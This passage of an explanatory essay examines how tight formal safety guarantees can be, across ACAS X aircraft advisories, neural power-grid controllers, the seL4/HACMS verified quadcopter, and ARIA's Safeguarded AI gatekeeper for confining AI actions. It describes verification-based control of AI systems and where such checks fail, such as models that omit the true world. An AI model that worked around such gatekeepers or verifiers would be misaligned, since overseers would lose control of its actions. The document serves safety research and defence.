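Without checks, the worst-case rule prevented most unsafe actions but left more than half the tasks undone. With an average of about one check per two tasks, it completed nearly all of them and was about as safe. Random checks gave much of the same benefit, but with almost twice as many unsafe actions.

When Akewar and Ranjan set a stricter limit, requiring the true world to stay on the list 99% of the time, SafeCommit's completion rate rose to 99.4%. It took unsafe actions in 0.6% of tasks and needed 0.68 checks per task. The extra caution led to more checks rather than fewer completed tasks, because checks in the simulator use few resources and always give the right answer. The simulator has only three to six worlds and three actions per task, and Akewar and Ranjan present the results as a test of the mechanism, not as a forecast for real agents.

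The calculation can stay practical even with many worlds, because SafeCommit merges all worlds in which the same actions are safe. With three actions, there are at most eight groups, even if the agent started with a million worlds. Merging does not change how cautious the rule is.

The 2.6% is also a rate per task, and Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that their guarantee for single decisions doesn't automatically give a tight guarantee for a long mission.

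### Where refinement fails

Some counterexamples are real, as when *k* varies unpredictably between patients or an opponent sets it, and no refinement can remove them.

Other counterexamples may be false, but only a dangerous experiment could show that they are. If the drug's effect might jump at some dose above 3, for example, no certified trial would reveal whether it does. Finding out whether an altered virus spreads between people is harder still. Tests on cells are safer, but using them in a proof requires a sound model of how infection in cells relates to infection in people.

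A refinement loop may also never finish. Suppose a program starts two counters at zero and adds 1 to both at every step, and the counters must never differ. The verifier might record that both are 0 at the start, then that both are 1 after one step, then that both are 2, and so on forever. It would finish at once if it used the rule that the counters are equal. Measurement has a similar problem near a threshold. If *k* is really 2.39, the doctor may need 19,600 readings instead of one to certify a dose of 5, and if *k* is exactly 2.4, no number of readings is sure to be enough.

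The most serious problem is a model that leaves something out. Refinement begins when a proof fails, so it finds places where the model allows too much. If the model allows too little, the proof succeeds and nobody looks for the mistake. Akewar and Ranjan tested this by leaving the true world off SafeCommit's list in about 10% of cases. Unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, yet the system never declined to act, because its checks could only distinguish between the worlds on the list. The planner that learns from successful plans has the same weakness. If nobody recorded the lorry's fuel level, the planner may send it out with an empty tank.

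Repeated refinement could make such omissions more likely. People will usually ask for a refinement when the verifier has blocked something they want to do, and every refinement removes possibilities from the model. Mistaken refinements would therefore tend to permit more actions.

### Whether AI systems can write the refinements

Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models for human experts to audit. For software, even an untrusted AI can suggest refinements. If it suggests tracking whether the two counters are equal, the verifier computes the refined model from the program itself, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. But the verifier cannot check a suggestion about the world, such as an upper limit on *k*.

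Recent experiments show that AI systems can write formal models of small, tidy domains, though not reliably. *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education* (2026) has an AI model describe matching tasks in PDDL, for robots that help teach autistic people. Whenever the model produced a description, the grammar was valid, so a grammar check would have missed all the errors in content. The content was right for all but one of the small tasks, which required matching coins to targets by symbol and number of angles. With five to nine items, errors appeared occasionally, several of them from updating the plan after someone had made a move.

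In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), neural networks learn the rules of sliding-tile puzzles. With five tiles, one type of model gave correct plans 98% of the time. With eight tiles, 31% of its plans in one set of results contained an illegal move, but none did in a second set.

Researchers also often evaluate learned models with measures that are unsuited to a safety proof. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) scores a learned model by the share of each action's conditions and effects that it recovers. A model with a high score may still be unsound, because a missing condition can make a planner fail, whereas an invented one only makes it more cautious. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, likewise warn that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because a planner may favour actions about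 which the model is too optimistic.

Stern and Juba's two rules avoid this by keeping every condition that the records don't rule out, so the model is guaranteed to be sound once someone has listed the variables that matter. An AI could help most by drawing up that list, since it may include the fuel tank when the engineers don't. But a proof that uses the list can't show that the list is complete.

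## Engineering systems with tight verified bounds

In some fields, engineers have a good list of the variables that matter and know the laws that connect them. Their proofs can be sound under stated assumptions and still precise enough to use.

### Safe regions for aircraft advisories

The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X as a successor to TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft. It tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, using a large table of scores to choose the advice. Its designers calculated the scores by giving each near collision a large penalty and each alert a small one. A near collision means that another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

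The table is too complex to verify directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe and compared these safe regions with the table. They assumed that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction, that the intruder's vertical speed is constant, and that the pilot follows the advice after a limited delay.

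Suppose a pilot flying at vertical speed *v* is advised to climb at *u* or faster, and accelerates upwards at *a* or more. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft gains at least *vt* + ½*at*² of height in time *t* until its vertical speed reaches *u*, and at least *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) after that. These minimums give the lowest path the aircraft could take. The advice is safe if the intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below that path.

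For example, suppose both aircraft are level and will come within 500 feet horizontally in 20 seconds. ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. Under the standard assumptions for this advice, the pilot stays level for 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft gains at least 336 feet in the 20 seconds, so climbing is safe if the intruder starts less than 236 feet above it. Similarly, descending is safe if the intruder starts less than 236 feet below. The verifier can therefore certify at least one of the two maneuvers whatever the intruder's height.

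Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove their regions safe for any length of time and any parameter values. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) carries the collision proof over from one formula for the safe region to an equivalent one that computers can check faster.

### Errors and false alarms in the table

In a first comparison, Jeannin and colleagues checked about 196 billion of the states in the table. In about 15 billion of them, the table's advice failed the safety test although other advice would have passed. In another 10 to 13 billion, no available advice passed.

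The designers of ACAS X considered many of these failures false alarms. The first test required every piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but the system often starts with mild advice, to avoid disturbing pilots, and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep getting closer.

The researchers therefore relaxed the specification, much as the planners of fail-safe trajectories did for cars. Advice now passes if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe. Failures fell to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The checks took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

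Some of the failures in the first test exposed real mistakes. In one, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second. If both continue, they pass about 560 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X tells the pilot to stop climbing. A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the intruder passes about 32 feet above. The ACAS X team had found the same problem in simulations and was already correcting it.

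The comparison assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also covers only the points stored in the table, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. So even though the safe regions are proven, the system has not been proven safe as it flies. The regions are also somewhat conservative, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but nobody has shown they are necessary.

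### The neural-network version

ACAS Xu, a version for drones, tells the aircraft to turn left or right. Its table was so large that developers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space.

Researchers have often tested the networks one at a time. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that a desired property for a distant, much slower intruder fails in 34 of the 45 networks. But such a property covers a single piece of advice and doesn't show whether the aircraft collide. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and obtained some guarantees, but no complete proof.

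In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every possible collision. They rounded the networks' inputs so that only finitely many cases remained. For each collision, they calculated which states could have led to it one second earlier and whether the networks would have given the necessary commands in those states. They repeated this until no earlier state was left or the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active.

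The assumptions of perfect sensors, instant response to commands and an intruder that flies straight all favoured the system. Even so, the method usually found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred with the original, unrounded networks. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

Bak and Tran then limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a case where the original networks led to a collision. The proven range therefore starts within 4% of a speed at which the system really fails, so the bound is hardly more cautious than it needs to be. However, the networks are supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards, and few drones could use a guarantee that starts at 1,000, which is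 close to the speed of sound.

In 300 million random simulated encounters, Bak and Tran saw no collisions when the drone flew faster than 452 feet per second. A tester might have wrongly concluded that faster drones were safe.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on the proven safe regions instead. Its verifier checks that a network gives only advice that a safe region permits, so it doesn't have to analyse the aircraft's motion again. For level flight, the verifier took about 20 minutes per network to prove that two vertical-advice networks are safe for unlimited time. It also found a case where another network's advice was to reverse from a climb into a dangerous descent.

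### Worst cases in a power grid

Power-grid operators have to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any equipment. A neural network can approximate these settings much faster than conventional software, but its settings might break a limit.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) computes the exact worst violation that such a neural network can cause in a simplified, linear model of the grid. Using the same kind of model, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reduced the worst violation of generator limits by at least 25% through changes in training. But the linear model leaves out voltage changes and does not over-approximate the full physics, so a bound that is exact in this model could still be too low for a real grid.

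Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use the full equations for alternating current. Their main design predicts the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The verifier then works as follows:

1. Let every customer's demand vary independently between 60% and 100% of its normal maximum.
2. Bound the voltages that the network could predict for any of these demands.
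3. Multiply the voltages by the known electrical properties of the lines to get the currents, and combine voltages and currents to get the power.
4. Search for the smallest violation of each limit that the verifier can prove is never exceeded.

The table shows the largest violation of a generator's power limit, in units of usually 100 megawatts. The first two columns of results are for networks that Giraud and colleagues trained to have low certified violations, and the last is for networks trained in the ordinary way.

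| Grid | Largest found in 5,000 tests | Certified maximum | Certified maximum, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.30 | 0.73 | 68.89 |
| 118 buses | 1.48 | 2.32 | 70.98 |
| 300 buses | 3.70 | 17.20 | 171.85 |
| 793 buses | 0.76 | 4.66 | 3,820 |

The true worst case lies between the largest violation found and the certified maximum. On the largest grid, the bound for ordinary training is nearly 30 times total demand, so it is useless. Special training reduced the bound by a factor of about 800, but it is still six times the largest violation found.

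The bounds are much tighter for some limits. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the predicted voltages never overload a line. On the 793-bus grid, it could only prove that voltages exceed their limits by no more than 35% of the normal voltage. Giraud and colleagues say this bound may have to fall further before wide use.

Part of the looseness in the bounds comes from the calculation. Large certified violations remained for the networks that predict voltages even when the researchers shrank the range of demands to almost nothing. The range itself may add more looseness, because the verifier lets each customer's demand vary independently, while demands in the training data tend to rise and fall together.

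Training for verification took 28 hours instead of 20 on the largest grid, and the solutions still cost close to the minimum. But the predicted voltages matched the real demand at individual buses less well, with average agreement on active power falling from 89.5% to 84.9%. This weakens the certificate, because it covers the predicted voltages, and the real grid will settle at different ones if those correspond to the wrong demand.

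Operators can avoid much of this difficulty by checking each answer for the actual demand instead of finding a worst case over all demands. Another tested design predicts only generator settings, then calculates the state of the whole grid with a conventional solver. This is still 40 to 140 times faster than conventional optimization. If the calculated state breaks a limit, the operator can fall back on that optimization.

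### The seL4 microkernel and HACMS

The seL4 microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls what every other program can access. Its developers proved that its code does only what its specification allows. They also proved that it can keep programs in separate partitions, so that one can't read or change another's data without permission. Another proof showed that the compiled program behaves like the source code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result.

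DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which aimed to protect vehicles from remote attacks. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that at the start, a team of professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

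The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved these properties:

- Attacks that exploit memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, don't work.
- The quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorized sender.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The attackers got another six weeks, again with the complete source code, and failed to break in.

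In the next phase, the researchers tested the separation between partitions. They ran verified flight software in one partition and an ordinary Linux system with a camera program in another, and gave the attackers full control of Linux. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera program but could not disrupt anything the quadcopter needed to fly. Boeing installed similar software on an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

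The six weeks of failed attacks complement the proof by testing whether its assumptions hold on a real vehicle, which the proof can't do. Without the proof, they would be weak evidence, because better attackers might succeed. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reports that a wider group of attackers at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021 also failed to hack the quadcopter. DARPA says that parts of the US government and industry have since adopted the programme's tools.

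### What lay outside the software proof

HACMS's guarantees depended on the assumptions that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. Its guarantee about messages didn't cover radio jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

*Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists further gaps that the seL4 proof had at the time. Nobody had verified the code that starts the kernel, and the proof used a simplified model of the processor's caches and memory management. It also didn't rule out timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

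Such gaps left bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language. Csmith, a program that generates random tests, found them in a part that the proof didn't cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware. It also found errors in the middle part of every other compiler tested, but about six years of processor time turned up none in CompCert's, which is verified.

The proof took much more work than the kernel itself. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another 11, plus nine for better tools. At the same rate, proving a million lines correct would take 1,100 person-years. Running the kernel takes little extra time, though. Sending a standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on a similar unverified kernel.

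Fisher and colleagues also attribute some of the effort to the specification. A correct compiler can be defined in a sentence: the program it produces must behave like the original. A correct microkernel has no such short definition, so its specification is much longer.

### Why these bounds can be tight

| | ACAS X safe regions | Grid networks | seL4 and HACMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Straight flight, perfect position data, an obedient pilot | Fixed grid, demands of 60–100% | Correct hardware, no physical access |
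| Horizon | Unlimited | One steady state | Unlimited |
| Size of the problem | 3 changing quantities | Up to 1,006 demand figures | About 10,000 lines of code in the kernel |
| Margin | 500 feet horizontally, 100 feet vertically | Certified generator violation is 1.6 to 6 times the largest found | None needed, because the code meets its specification exactly |
| Cost in use | Earlier or stronger alerts | Up to 42% more training time | Messages about 10% slower |

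Knowing the physical laws helps most when the calculation is also exact. For aircraft, the researchers solved the equations of motion with a formula, so the bounds don't widen at every step as they do in reachability analysis. Engineers know the power grid's equations equally well, but there the verifier has to bound a neural network's output and then multiply uncertain voltages by uncertain currents.

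The aircraft proof also depends on how much the model allows the aircraft to accelerate in the wrong direction during the 5 seconds before the pilot obeys. If it allows an acceleration of half of gravity, the aircraft in the earlier example could be 517 feet below its starting height after 20 seconds, instead of 336 feet above it. Climbing would then be provably safe only if the intruder were more than 617 feet below that starting height. Allowing this acceleration moves the limit by 853 feet, but with a delay of 1 second it would move the limit by only 74 feet. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such a strong acceleration may be unrealistic.

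Feedback keeps the uncertainty from growing after that. The pilot corrects the vertical speed, and ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice as the encounter develops.

The software case relies heavily on an environment built to fit the proof. Fisher and colleagues recommend writing code and proof together rather than verifying existing code, so that programmers can choose designs that are easier to verify. They also recommend verifying only the code that security depends on. The proof for seL4 didn't have to describe the camera program, because the kernel limits what any program in that partition can do.

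### An intruder that can manoeuvre

Removing one assumption can make a precise guarantee useless. If the intruder in the first aircraft example can climb or descend as fast as the pilot has been told to, and starts without delay, it can climb or descend 461 feet in 20 seconds, compared with the pilot's 336. Climbing is provably safe only if the intruder starts more than 225 feet below, and descending only if it starts more than 225 feet above. If it starts in between, the verifier can't certify either maneuver. Warning the pilot earlier doesn't help, because the intruder can match the climb for as long as it lasts.

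*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies at constant velocity and treats the encounter as a game between the two aircraft. Coordination can make the game much easier, because the worst case disappears if the intruder's own system directs it to descend whenever the other aircraft climbs and its pilot obeys.

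But pilots don't always obey TCAS. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A model that lets pilots follow either instruction has to include cases where both aircraft turn towards each other.

### People and broken lines in the grid

The grid model treats customers as ranges of demand, so their choices matter only if those choices push demand outside the ranges. Suppose a substation can supply 4 megawatts to 1,000 homes, and a fuse limits each home to 14 kilowatts. The fuses put a sound limit on combined demand without a model of human behaviour, but that limit is 14 megawatts, so the verifier can't certify the substation. The homes may never have drawn more than 2 megawatts together, because people use their kettles and ovens at different times.

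That record works as a limit until something coordinates the customers. If a cheap night rate makes every household charge a car at 7 kilowatts at midnight, demand reaches 7 megawatts. The differences between households no longer cancel out, just as the errors didn't when the crates were weighed on one faulty scale. The company could install a controller that caps the chargers' total power at a lower level. That cap would hold whatever people chose, as long as the controller worked and nobody hacked it.

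Accounting for power line failures makes the model larger. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible states with one line broken and 499,500 with two. Operators commonly plan for any single failure, but a storm or an attacker can break many lines at once.

### Faulty hardware and stolen keys

The seL4 proof assumes that memory keeps what the kernel wrote there. If the proof instead allowed any number of bits to change at any time, one possible change would give the Linux partition access to the flight controls, so the verifier could no longer prove that the two are separated.

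The original proof can still apply if memory faults are limited. Common error-correcting memory repairs one wrong bit in each group of 64, so the kernel gets correct data as long as no group has more than one wrong bit when the processor reads it. This assumption is reasonable for rare, independent faults caused by cosmic rays. It is less safe against an attacker, because on some memory chips a program can change neighbouring bits by repeatedly accessing the same locations, an attack called Rowhammer.

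The guarantee can also fail to protect people even when the proof holds. If someone steals the operator's key, the quadcopter accepts the thief's messages as valid, and the proof guarantees that it acts on them. HACMS researchers later added a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. In a demonstration with the Little Bird, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area. The geofence works regardless of who gives the orders or why, but it can't prevent harm inside the permitted area.

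## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme chose to verify

ARIA, the British research agency, set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to build guaranteed safe AI and try it on real problems. ARIA planned to test whether an AI controller with a proven safety bound could outperform controllers without one. It cancelled that experiment before it began, and most of the programme's new projects are proofs about software.

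### The gatekeeper in the first thesis

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. Some frontier AI models would help build it by drafting a world model and a specification for human experts to audit. Others would search for proofs that the probability of harm stays below a threshold. A small, verified program would check those proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them. A separate training process would produce a controller that is easy to verify.

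He divided the programme into three parts and gave each a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Part | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training model and specify their own systems |
| Machine learning | Training an AI to satisfy such a specification wouldn't be competitive | A controller with proven bounds that beats uncertified ones in simulation, on both performance and resilience |
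| Applications | Nobody would use the result | An organisation running such a system in practice |

The machine-learning demonstration would have directly measured how much performance is lost by requiring a guarantee. If the world model had allowed for too many possible outcomes, the certified controller would have had to avoid useful actions and would probably have performed worse in the comparison.

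### An economic bar of 5%

Dalrymple wanted the main developers and governments to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the period of greatest danger was over. He thought they might agree if this period lasted less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value during that time.

The reasoning comes from a simplified game. If the work takes too long and earns too little, the players are better off without an agreement. If the wait is somewhat shorter, they would all gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it. If it is short enough, keeping the agreement becomes rational. Dalrymple illustrated this with figures that are not measurements. He put the perception at the time at a 30-year wait for 3% of the value. He hoped a successful programme would shift this perception to 13 years and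 6%, and he put the reality after such a programme at 10 years and 20%.

A 5% threshold lets a gatekeeper be very conservative, but whether it meets the threshold depends on which actions it refuses to certify. A gatekeeper might meet it by certifying nearly everything needed to balance power grids, and nothing in most other fields. One that certifies 5% of the actions in every field might earn nothing, because most jobs need more than that. In the drug example, doses up to 3 made up 30% of the range, but none of them treated the patient.

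The low bar also depends on the agreement. Without it, a company that keeps its AI behind a gatekeeper and gets 20% of the possible value has to compete with companies that get all of it.

### Problems that suit a proof

Dalrymple wanted the first applications to meet several criteria, including these:

- Known in principle: scientists broadly agree on how the system works, and people can measure it in enough detail.
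- Predictable in principle: small differences in the starting state don't swamp the forecast.
- Scalable: the problem comes in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today.
- Comparable: operators already have some way of managing the system, against which researchers can measure a new one.

He wanted the main difficulty to be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". The first two criteria rule out much of the looseness caused by ignorance or chaos, so what remains comes mainly from calculation. Success would therefore have been good evidence about power grids and supply chains, but weak evidence about domains that scientists understand poorly.

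The other two criteria would have made the results informative even if the method failed. Researchers could have increased the size of a problem step by step to find the point at which the bounds became too loose to use. They could also have compared performance with that of the existing controller to measure how much was lost by requiring a proof.

Of the candidates Dalrymple listed, allocating capacity in a mobile network meets the criteria fairly well. Weather prediction meets them less well, because weather is a standard example of a chaotic system.

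### Backup policies and weaker estimates

To address overcaution, the first thesis included a backup policy that would take over whenever the verifier couldn't certify the main one, like the fallback controller in the Simplex architecture. Dalrymple also suggested verifying during operation, as the online methods for cars do.

With a backup policy, an overly cautious verifier reduces the benefit instead of stopping the system. Suppose the main policy cuts a grid's running costs by 10% and the backup saves nothing. If the verifier rejects the main policy 40% of the time, and the savings are spread evenly over time, the system saves 6%. If it rejects the main policy 95% of the time, the system saves 0.5%, which may not cover the cost of verification.

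In version 1.1 of the thesis, Dalrymple also widened the programme "beyond sound bounds". It would now accept estimates that are only asymptotically correct, meaning they approach the right answer as computation increases, provided their developers used adversarial training. He explained that the earlier wording had excluded some approaches he wanted to explore.

Suppose a verifier simulates a plan 10,000 times and sees no harm. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero. This estimate is asymptotically correct, but if the true risk in the model were one in 10,000, the verifier would see no harm 37% of the time. A statistical bound from the same simulations is that the risk is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A sound bound is never below the model's true risk, but it might be 5%, and a verifier with a 1% limit would then reject the plan.

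Accepting the weaker estimates would let a verifier approve more actions, but some approvals could be wrong even if the world model were perfect. Adversarial search reduces this risk by looking for the most harmful values of quantities whose probabilities are unknown. It can still miss them, as attacks on image classifiers sometimes do.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to run the main machine-learning phase throughout 2026 and 2027, with £18 million for one non-profit. It had already funded some teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the phase.

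Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for, so a specialised team was worth much less. He had already told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked why they didn't stop at once.

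ARIA next dropped the second phase of the applications work, for which it had planned a little over £8 million. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through systems with guarantees, at much less risk than through a general chatbot. According to ARIA's programme page, this plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress had proved wrong.

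Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In version 2.0 of the thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity and extend to physical systems such as power grids as the tools mature.

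ARIA doesn't say that the bounds were too loose, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone had tried to compute them for the planned controllers. Its forecast about general-purpose models may well be right, but even if a model can write the proofs, somebody still has to build a certified grid controller and compare it with the alternatives to find out whether it would save money.

The second reason also affects how tight the bounds need to be. The 5% bar made sense as part of an agreement that would restrain everyone. If no agreement is coming, a grid operator will choose a certified controller only if it performs about as well as an uncertified one, or if the guarantee is worth the lost performance.

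### What the application teams produced

ARIA had already funded a first phase of applications by nine research teams across the UK, two of them led by Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). The budget was £5.4 million, and ARIA let these projects run to their scheduled end when it dropped the second phase.

ARIA's 2024 call for proposals asked these teams to find out what customers needed, collect data, draft models and specifications by hand, prepare test problems of increasing difficulty, and design ways to evaluate future controllers. It did not ask them for certified controllers. Computing bounds and comparing performance would have come later, with tools from the other parts of the programme.

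The team that ARIA describes in most detail worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. ARIA reports no certified policy from this project, so it does not report how many deliveries a verifier would allow or how much the guarantee would reduce performance.

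ARIA's programme pages give no such figures for energy, driving, biopharmaceutical manufacturing or any other application either, though individual teams may have published their own results. The first phase was never meant to produce these figures, so their absence from ARIA's pages isn't evidence that certified controllers performed badly.

The theory projects, which ARIA kept, address the problem of conservatism more directly. ARIA funded 22 of them to develop languages for writing world models, aiming to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of application. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 as active and seven as closed, including Kosoy's project on learning theory. It gave no reasons for the closures. Capucci and Myers, who studied how combining components uses up a safety margin, each lead an active project.

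A good language makes a sound model easier to write and check, but doesn't make it precise.

### Why software is an easier target

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for proofs about security-critical software. It has since awarded £22 million, more than a third of the programme's total budget, to eight projects on production software and hardware. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

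ARIA's cybersecurity call limits the problem to "pure cyber" attacks, in which the attacker can only send bits to a system over a network or another connection. ARIA argues that the ways to attack such a system are bounded and that engineers can, in principle, describe them completely. If they then prove that the code always behaves as intended, the attacker has nothing to exploit.

Here, a model that lets the attacker send any sequence of bits can still be useful, because the program's designers decide what each sequence does and can make the program reject malformed ones. Nobody has that kind of control over how a person reacts to a message.

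As with the unpickable lock, the attacker model still needs limits, because one of the possible sequences contains the correct secret key. Cryptographers therefore assume that the attacker doesn't have the secret and can't do enough computing to find it.

ARIA leaves out misconfigured systems, attacks that trick people, tampering with suppliers' products, and leaks through physical effects such as power use. It estimates that pure cyber attacks, which exclude these, account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs would not stop the other attacks, but defenders could then concentrate on them.

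Dalrymple's favourite early target was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar facilities. It needs no model of electricity or water. It can keep forged commands out of a power station, but it can't predict whether a genuine command will cause a blackout. Similarly, a proof about software that confines an AI agent can show that the agent has no network access, but not that the emails it is allowed to send are harmless.

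In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) argues for the new projects on the grounds that AI can now find security holes faster than defenders can install fixes, while a proof can rule out a whole class of holes at once. As an example of what AI can already do, she describes how developers used a general-purpose model to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the language Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

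That guarantee is exact and useful, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Ammann acknowledges that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is hard.

ARIA therefore planned to have an independent team attack each system. Projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. The attacks should find mistakes in the assumptions, but they won't measure how conservative each system is unless the teams also record which legitimate messages, programs or features they had to exclude to complete the proof.

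### How each camp can read the change

A supporter can argue that ARIA followed its own reasoning. Attackers with capable AI are an urgent problem, proofs about software don't depend on an international agreement, and HACMS had shown that verified vehicles could withstand expert attack. AI may now reduce the labour that kept such proofs rare. Physical systems remain part of ARIA's plan, which resembles Goldhaber's spreading oil spot.

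ARIA had excluded verified software from its 2024 call because experts already considered it possible and valuable. According to the call, the world model in such work is implicit in the specification. ARIA has therefore moved to a field that hardly needs a sound and usable model of the physical or social world, which is the disputed part of guaranteed safe AI. A critic can object that success there would be little evidence about the systems the gatekeeper was designed for. Hatfield-Dodds had already complained of this kind of retreat to narrow domains.

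The supporter is right about the stated reasons, but the critic is right that the programme didn't test whether its bounds would be too loose, because it stopped before computing them. When time became short, one of the approach's best-funded backers chose to spend its money on the areas where world models are smallest.

Ammann's thesis leaves open whether ARIA will call for applications again in 2027. The programme ends that December, and the pilot projects alone were supposed to take 12 to 15 months, so a new team working on a power grid or a supply chain would have less time than the first teams had to prepare.
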